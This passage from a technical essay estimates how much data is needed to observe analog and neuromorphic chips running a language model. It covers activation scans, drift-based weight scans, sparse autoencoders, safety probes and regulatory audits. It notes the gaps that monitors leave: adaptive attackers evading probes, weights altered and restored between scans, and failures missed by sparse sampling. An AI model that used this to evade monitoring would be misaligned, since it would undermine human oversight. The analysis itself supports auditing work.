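An observer may not need every junction. The pressure of a gas can be predicted without tracking its molecules, and Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2023), in *Mean field theory of self-organizing memristive connectomes*, derive a similarly compact description of a nanowire network. It replaces all the junction states with a single average, $g$, between 0 and 1. The conductance between two electrodes is

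$$G = G_{\min}(1 + \chi g),$$

where $\chi$ sets how far the conductance can rise, about a hundredfold in their experiments. The average changes according to

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = P\,(1-g) - D\,g.$$

$P$ is the rate at which junctions strengthen and $D$ the rate at which they weaken. A higher voltage increases $P$ and decreases $D$ exponentially. Both rates depend on the applied voltage divided by $1 + \chi g$, so the effect of a given voltage shrinks as the network becomes more conductive.

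According to the paper, the theory has four free parameters. After fitting, it reproduced how a real network's conductance rose during 100 seconds at 2 V and fell afterwards. This one equation may be more useful for predicting the conductance between those two electrodes than an uncertain map of millions of junctions.

Some evidence also suggests that a few electrodes capture much of what matters for computing. These networks often serve as reservoirs, which transform an input into many signals for a separately trained output layer. Caravelli and colleagues cite simulations in which reading a limited number of electrodes worked nearly as well as reading every node, though they want tests on harder tasks. But good performance on a known task does not guarantee that the electrode readings can show how the network will respond to an unfamiliar input.

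The one-variable theory does not include location, so it could not represent the patch that remained in the corner after the conductance between the electrodes had recovered. It also assumes that all junctions have the same properties and leaves out the stepwise conductance of very thin filaments. The 2023 tomography experiment used a model between the two extremes, which represents the network as a grid of 441 nodes. This model reproduced the spreading and fading of traces in even networks, but each node stands for a whole region of wires.

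The average is least reliable when the network is about to switch between low and high conductance. In simulations that Caravelli and colleagues describe, the junctions followed the average closely at low voltage. Near the transition, their states spread apart, small fluctuations grew, and the theory no longer predicted even the average correctly.

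## What observation rate full interpretability would require

The number of bits per second an observer needs depends on what counts as understanding a network, and researchers haven't agreed on that. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability (the effort to work out the computations inside neural networks), points out that the field has no accepted metrics for whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ties the field's work to concrete scientific and engineering goals, and different goals need different data. Full interpretability therefore has no single agreed rate, but one can define levels of observation and calculate the rate for each.

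### One model, five levels

Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each layer passes 8,192 activations to the next for every token. This example assumes that crossbars of 256 × 256 cells hold the weights and that the model processes 1,000 tokens per second. Activation rates are proportional to that speed.

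At the lowest level, an activation classifier runs on the chips and sends out only its score. At 1,000 tokens per second, one 16-bit score per token requires 16 kbit/s.

If the classifier runs outside the chips, they must export the activations it reads. For a single layer, this requires 8,192 × 16 × 1,000 = 131 Mbit/s. Exporting the output activations of all 80 layers requires 10.5 Gbit/s.

The next level adds the results inside each layer, which come from seven matrices. Four of them belong to attention, the part that brings in information from earlier tokens. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, and *LIMINAL* (2025) gives the size of a head as 128. The query matrix therefore has 64 × 128 = 8,192 outputs, the key and value matrices have 8 × 128 = 1,024 each, and a fourth matrix returns 8,192 values to the main path. In the rest of the layer, two matrices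 expand the activations to 28,672 values each and a third reduces them to 8,192 again. One layer's MVMs produce

$$8{,}192 + 2 \times 1{,}024 + 8{,}192 + 2 \times 28{,}672 + 8{,}192 = 83{,}968$$

outputs per token. At 8 bits each, 80 layers produce 54 Gbit/s.

The hardware computes these outputs in pieces. A crossbar accepts only 256 inputs, so an output that depends on 8,192 inputs is the sum of partial results from 32 crossbars. The last matrix in the layer has 28,672 inputs and needs 112 crossbars for each output. That makes

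$$75{,}776 \times 32 + 8{,}192 \times 112 = 3{,}342{,}336$$

partial sums per layer and 267 million for the whole model. At 12 bits each, the width of the numbers from the HERMES converters, they amount to 3.2 Tbit/s.

| What leaves the chips | Values per token | Bits per value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier's score | 1 | 16 | 16 kbit/s |
| One layer's activations | 8,192 | 16 | 131 Mbit/s |
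| Activations passed between all layers | 655,360 | 16 | 10.5 Gbit/s |
| All MVM outputs | 6.7 million | 8 | 54 Gbit/s |
| All partial sums | 267 million | 12 | 3.2 Tbit/s |

While the network computes, an observer can measure only the sum of the device currents on each wire, because the individual currents merge there. If each device's current could be measured by a separate converter, 8-bit readings would total about 550 Tbit/s. An observer who has the weights can instead calculate the individual currents from the inputs.

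The table omits attention weights. For each new token, every attention head calculates how strongly to weight each earlier token. With 10,000 tokens of context, 64 heads in each of 80 layers produce 51 million such weights per token, more than seven times the number of MVM outputs. Exporting them would add a lot of data but hardly any information, because they can be computed from the queries and keys, which the MVM outputs already include.

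### What the links can carry

A chip's external link can be much slower than its internal connections. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that keeps a network's weights in its own memory, has an on-chip memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second, or 104 Tbit/s, according to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026). Each NorthPole card connects to its server through eight lanes of third-generation PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards, which carry about 63 Gbit/s in each direction. The on-chip bandwidth is about 1,650 times that of the link.

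One such link could easily carry the activations passed between layers, and could carry all the MVM outputs at 85% of its capacity. The partial sums would need 51 such links, or seven 16-lane PCIe 5.0 links, which carry about 500 Gbit/s each.

Spread over the hardware, even the partial sums are manageable. The 80 layers fill 1,044,480 crossbars, or 16,320 chips the size of HERMES. Each chip produces

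$$64 \times 256 \times 12\ \text{bits} \times 1{,}000\ \text{per second} = 197\ \text{Mbit/s},$$

which gigabit Ethernet can carry. This is far below the peak rate of HERMES, because each crossbar performs only one MVM per millisecond and is idle more than 99.9% of the time. Each chip has to buffer only 25 kilobytes per token.

The hard part is then gathering, storing and analysing 3.2 Tbit/s from thousands of chips. This gets harder if the operator uses the idle time to serve more people. At 100,000 tokens per second, each chip would produce 20 Gbit/s and the whole system 320 Tbit/s.

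### Scanning weights that only drift

Weights don't have to leave the chips for every token. One scan of 70 billion weights at 4 bits each produces 280 Gbit, which takes 4.4 seconds to send over a link like NorthPole's. Recording the conductances at 9 bits each, enough to cover the range of a HERMES weight, would produce 630 Gbit and take 10 seconds.

How soon the observer has to repeat the scan depends on how fast the weights change. Under the drift law, a conductance falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ when the time since programming grows by the ratio

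$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} = (1-\varepsilon)^{-1/\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$ and a tolerance of 5%, the ratio between successive scan times is $0.95^{-20} = 2.79$. If the first scan is one hour after programming, the next is due at 2.8 hours, then at 7.8 hours, 22 hours, 2.5 days, 7 days, 20 days, 55 days, 5 months, 14 months and 3.3 years. These eleven scans cover the first five years and produce about 3.1 Tbit in total. That is an average of 20 kbit/s, little more than the data rate of a single classifier's score. A tolerance of 1% would require 54 scans over the same period.

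The observer can scan even less often than this by correcting for the drift that all devices share, which leaves only the differences between devices. If the observer corrects for an exponent of 0.05 and a particular device has 0.06, the error grows as if $\nu$ were 0.01 and reaches 5% only after the time since programming has grown by a factor of $0.95^{-100} = 169$. A scan one hour after programming would then stay accurate to within 5% for a week, and the next scan for more than three years.

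Weights also change for reasons other than drift. Read disturb depends on the number of reads rather than the time since programming, a device can fail suddenly, and someone can rewrite a weight. An observer who follows the drift schedule might not notice a change made in the second year until the fourth. Scanning every month would catch it much sooner and still average only about 107 kbit/s over five years, so there is little reason to scan less often. Irregular intervals would also make it harder for someone to alter the weights and restore them before the next scan.

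### Scanning a chip that learns

If the chip keeps learning, the scan rate has to match the update rate. At one update per second, complete scans require 280 Gbit/s, enough to fill more than four links like NorthPole's. At one update per token, they require 280 Tbit/s, 87 times the rate for all partial sums.

Sending only the weights that have changed can reduce this. Each needs an address as well as a value, and numbering 70 billion weights takes 37 bits, so a changed weight costs 41 bits instead of 4. The method saves data as long as fewer than about a tenth of the weights change between reports. If 1% change every second, the rate is

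$$7 \times 10^8\ \text{per second} \times 41\ \text{bits} \approx 29\ \text{Gbit/s}.$$

However, the chip must identify which weights changed. A digital learning rule can record where it wrote, but a pulse changes an analog device by a somewhat random amount, so the chip has to read the device again to find its new value. Devices also change without any pulse from the learning rule.

An observer could scan less often and accept gaps. Two scans an hour apart show the net change in each weight, but not whether a weight moved and came back, or the order in which several weights changed. That may be enough to check what a chip has learned, but not to work out which inputs it learned that from.

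### What researchers have stored from digital models

The largest published effort of this kind on digital models is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), a set of interpretability tools for the company's Gemma 3 language models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. For the original *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations, roughly a fifth as much.

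At the example model's speed, 110 petabytes would hold 2.7 years of the activations passed between layers, about six months of all the MVM outputs, or just over three days of the partial sums.

The Gemma Scope tools are mainly sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Lieberum and colleagues trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Saving the activations for 8 billion tokens at 32 bits, from one position in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, took about 100 tebibytes. They kept the data on disk because storing it for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than computing it again. To train a single autoencoder without waiting for data, they had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk,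 close to the 1.3 gigabytes per second that the example model's layers pass on.

All this data was sampled to build tools, not recorded continuously from a deployed model. The text came from the same kinds of sources as the models' training data. For the chat versions, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used prompts from public collections and the models' own answers to them. The volumes therefore show how much data it took to build the tools once, but not how much it would take to use them for monitoring.

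A trained autoencoder could reduce the bandwidth needed for monitoring. Some autoencoders in the second release have dictionaries of about 262,000 entries, of which roughly 100 are active for each token. Recording an 18-bit index and an 8-bit strength for each active entry would take 2,600 bits per layer, compared with 131,072 bits for the activations themselves. Monitoring all 80 layers of the example model would then require 208 Mbit/s instead of 10.5 Gbit/s.

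The saving in bandwidth requires extra computation. To find the active entries, each layer needs an encoder with 8,192 × 262,144 weights. Across 80 layers, that is 172 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself has. Dictionaries of 16,384 entries would reduce this to 11 billion, but McDougall and colleagues note that autoencoders introduce errors and that narrower ones completely miss some features that wider ones capture. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure an autoencoder's quality, so an observer can't say how much of the network's state the active entries preserve.

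### How far a single score goes

Companies already monitor language models using far less data than a full set of activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reads one layer in the middle of the model. The best ones performed about as well as a separate language model instructed to judge the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This work informed classifiers that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini.

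Combining the classifier with the language model worked even better. The system accepted the classifier's score when it was clearly high or low and passed the uncertain cases, about 8%, to the language model. A chip could save bandwidth in a similar way by exporting the activations of all layers only when a score is uncertain. If that happened for 8% of tokens, the average rate would fall from 10.5 to 0.84 Gbit/s.

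Reading more of the model doesn't always improve the result. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compared a small classifier, which reads one layer at the last token of the prompt, with a large one, which reads every layer at every token. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the small classifier has 3,584 weights and the large one 100,352. If both ran outside the chips of the example model, the small classifier would need 131 kilobits once per prompt and the large one a continuous 10.5 Gbit/s. The small classifier needed fewer labelled training examples to come close to its best performance. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the large classifier overtook it when examples were plentiful.

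The classifier could also run inside the crossbars. A linear classifier calculates a weighted sum of activations, which is what a summing wire does. Its 8,192 weights would fit on one extra wire in each of the 32 crossbars that already receive the activations, and the other devices would undergo no extra reads. But the classifier's weights would drift along with the network's, so its scores would need regular checks on known inputs.

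Activation classifiers also tolerate some measurement error. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the number format and how many texts a graphics processor handled together, which changes how it rounds. In a common 16-bit format, the rounding differences moved the activations by about 1%. When the classifiers read the activations at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed across all the variations.

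An error of 1% corresponds to about 7 bits, which suggests that 16 bits per activation may be more than such an observer needs. Two differences complicate the comparison with analog hardware. The rounding errors in Khatri's experiments had no consistent direction, while drift lowers many conductances together. Language models also have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. If a typical activation is 1 and the largest is 500, an 8-bit converter that divides the range from −500 to 500 evenly has steps of almost 4, so it records the typical activation as zero.

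### Recording the text and recomputing the rest

An observer with a copy of the weights may not need to export activations, because recording the inputs can be enough, as with a replay on Loihi. The observer stores the tokens, which takes 32 kbit/s at 32 bits per token, and calculates the activations on another computer.

The observer has to feed the second computer the tokens that the chip produced. If the copy generates its own text, small differences soon make that text diverge from the chip's. In Khatri's tests, changing only how many texts the processor handled together in the common 16-bit format made two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of the classifiers' verdicts changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% where they matched.

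Analog errors limit this method. At the 3-bit to 4-bit precision of HERMES, a calculation from the intended weights could be off by much more than 1%. A recent scan would reduce the error, but no copy can reproduce the read noise. If that noise tipped a close decision toward a harmful choice, the recomputed activations would show that the decision was close but not what tipped it. The method also requires a second machine that can run the whole model, although it could check only part of the traffic.

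### Recovering the activity of many neurons from a few

On spiking chips with few analog channels, the observer has to choose which neurons to read as well as which layers. Neuroscientists face the same problem on a larger scale, because they can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons involved in a behaviour. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) explains why such a small sample can be enough.

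In many experiments, the activity of hundreds of neurons varies along only a few dimensions. For example, if 100 neurons all follow different mixtures of two underlying signals, recording a handful of them is enough to recover both signals. Gao and Ganguli relate the number of dimensions to the complexity of the task. For a task with $K$ parameters, such as the direction of an arm movement and the time since it began, they define a neuronal task complexity. According to a later review, *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022), it is proportional to

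$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{L_k}{\lambda_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the range of a parameter and $\lambda_k$ is how far that parameter must change before the activity becomes substantially different. If directions cover 360° and activity changes every 60°, while movements last 600 milliseconds and activity changes every 100, the product is 6 × 6 = 36. This roughly counts the distinct patterns of activity that can occur.

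For a given accuracy, the number of neurons the observer must record grows with $K$ times the logarithm of this complexity and doesn't depend on the size of the network. Doubling both ranges in the example raises the product from 36 to 144, but its logarithm grows by only 39%. Gao and Ganguli confirmed the logarithmic relation in recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions.

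Those recordings were averages over many trials. Gao and Ganguli derived a separate condition for single trials and tested it in a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose signals lay in 20 dimensions. Their formula implies that recording 75 neurons in 75 trials is just enough at the noise level they used. An observer who records 1.5% of a network's neurons might therefore recover its overall dynamics.

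This would help users of BrainScaleS or DYNAP-SE2, but it depends on two conditions. The activity pattern must be spread roughly at random across the neurons, and, as the 2022 review stresses, the unrecorded neurons must be statistically similar to the recorded ones. A neuron that responds only to one rare input violates both conditions. If one of the 5,000 neurons is like this, a random sample of 75 has a 1.5% chance of including it.

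Recording neurons simultaneously can also matter. According to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), complex activity often reduces to a few patterns, but states such as engagement affect many neurons at once. In recordings of one neuron at a time, these shared changes look like random noise. An observer who combines separate runs on an analog chip could likewise mistake shared changes for noise.

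### A recording of every transistor

Complete data might still be worthwhile if it guaranteed an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether it does, using a system that engineers already understand. They ran an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in early home computers, as it started three video games. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of state per second (12 Gbit/s) without measurement noise, slightly more data than the activations passed between the example language model's layers.

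Jonas and Kording then applied standard methods from neuroscience, first disabling one transistor at a time. For 1,565 of the 3,510 transistors, this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, because those transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, which that game happened to need and another didn't. This result could be misread as evidence that the chip has a transistor for Donkey Kong.

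Next they looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a neuroscientist might look for neurons that respond to light. They found several, but none directly helped set the brightness. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The results were correct but gave little idea of how the processor works. The methods didn't reveal its division into registers, an instruction decoder and an arithmetic unit.

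Jonas and Kording acknowledge several of the experiment's limits. They observed only the start of three games, so many of the processor's functions may never have been active. They used classic methods, and their dimensionality reduction could find only linear relationships. Simpler programs that isolate one operation could have made the tests more informative. Most importantly, the experiment shows only that those methods failed. The complete wiring diagram made an exact simulation possible, and an engineer with better methods might learn much more from the same data.

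Artificial neural networks are a second example. Gao and Ganguli observed in 2015 that researchers knew every connection and every neuron's activity in these networks, and could perform almost any experiment on them, but still did not meaningfully understand how they worked. Interpretability has advanced since then, but complete access still doesn't make a classifier reliable. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that read every layer of a 72-billion-parameter model and was trained on a million labelled examples to tell true statements from false ones. Given one true statement and one false one, it would still rank them in the wrong order 5.6% of the time. The activations were exact, so reading them more precisely would not have helped.

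### What a sparse observer misses

The main objection to observing less is that someone has to decide in advance what to look for. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how well activation classifiers transfer by training each one on one kind of conversation and testing it on other kinds that involved the same concept. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

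| What the classifier detects | Score on other kinds of real conversation |
|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.59 |

The last classifier performed close to chance. It had learned to recognise one way of failing to follow an instruction, such as an unjustified refusal, which barely helped it recognise others, such as contradicting a document the user had supplied. Training on many kinds of failure fixes this only for the kinds included in the training data.

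Kramár and colleagues found a related problem: classifiers trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, partly because averaging diluted the signal. If 100 of 100,000 tokens are harmful, they contribute 0.1% of the average. Taking the highest score instead of the average helped, and this requires the monitor to score every token. Even the improved classifiers didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them.

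A temporary recording would partly answer the objection. One hour of the activations passed between the example model's layers takes up 4.7 terabytes, which fits on a single large drive. The system could keep overwriting the oldest data and save the last hour whenever a classifier, a user report or an outside event raised concern. Investigators could then look for things that no classifier was built to detect, but only if someone noticed the problem within an hour, before the data was overwritten.

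Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone noticing. Suppose the system keeps a complete recording of 1% of conversations, chosen at random. To have a 95% chance of capturing at least one example of a new kind of failure, it has to wait until

$$1 - 0.99^n = 0.95,$$

which gives $n \approx 298$ occurrences. This is useful for a common fault in a chatbot, but not for a failure that does serious harm the first time it happens. And someone would still have to recognise the failure in the recording, which is the step that defeated the methods in the microprocessor experiment.

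### Do neuromorphic chips escape auditing?

Kashif and colleagues argued in February 2026 that neuromorphic systems resist the three kinds of audit on which AI regulation relies: black-box audits, which test inputs and outputs; white-box audits, which inspect weights and activations; and outside-the-box audits, which examine documents about training data and development. In their view, this is because learning on the chip keeps changing the weights, often in analog form, and makes training hard to separate from use. They conclude that rules requiring inspectable weights, such as those they find in the EU's AI Act, no longer fit these systems.

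The argument doesn't apply to chips whose weights stay fixed during use. A HERMES chip holds 17 megabits of weights at 4 bits each, which take 17 milliseconds to send over gigabit Ethernet, and drift requires new scans less and less often. Kashif and colleagues' own performance example is a NorthPole system running a 3-billion-parameter language model with 4-bit digital weights. One card's link could carry all 12 Gbit of those weights in a fifth of a second. Regulators can inspect the weights of such chips, though they may need a new measure of the chips' computing power, as Kashif and colleagues also argue.

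For chips that learn, the required observation rate depends on the size of the network and how the chip stores its weights. BrainScaleS-2 stores 131,072 weights as 6-bit digital numbers. A complete copy is 0.8 megabits and takes less than a millisecond to send over gigabit Ethernet, so an auditor could follow its learning closely if the chip delivered the data that fast. TEXEL is smaller, but its learning signals are analog currents. If one converter has to measure a given current in each of a core's 4,860 learning synapses, at 10 milliseconds per synapse, a single pass takes 49 seconds, while some of the signals change within 10 milliseconds. Almost any link could carry this data, so the obstacle is access to the signals, not bandwidth. Access is most limited in a self-assembled nanowire network, where 16 electrodes on the edge can't determine the internal state at any data rate.

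The outside-the-box audit is also more feasible than the argument suggests. A chip that learns from its surroundings has no stored training set, but its operator could record what its sensors deliver. A camera that sends a million 32-bit events per second produces 32 Mbit/s, or about 350 gigabytes per day. Storing this is affordable, although recording everyone who passes the camera would raise privacy problems.

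As a substitute for exporting weights, Kashif and colleagues propose a weight-change ratio. Many chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule updates a synapse. The chip counts the flagged weights over a certain number of inferences and divides by the total:

$$\text{WTR} = \frac{\Delta W_{\text{flags}}}{W_{\text{total}}}.$$

A low, steady ratio indicates that the network is nearly frozen, and a sudden rise indicates that it is adapting or that someone has tampered with it. Any chip could log one 32-bit number per second, a rate of 32 bit/s.

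The ratio doesn't show which weights changed or by how much. If someone changed 1,000 of the example model's 70 billion weights, the ratio would rise by about 0.000001%. On analog hardware, it also misses the slow changes that drift and read disturb make to conductances, because these don't involve the learning rule and would leave the flags at zero.

Test inputs could cover part of that gap. Sending one fixed input vector through every crossbar of the example model and recording the partial sums produces 3.2 Gbit of data, about 1% of a full scan. Comparing these sums with previous results would reveal widespread drift, even if no flag had been raised. A change to a few weights could still be indistinguishable from read noise, and finding it would require many more test inputs or a scan.
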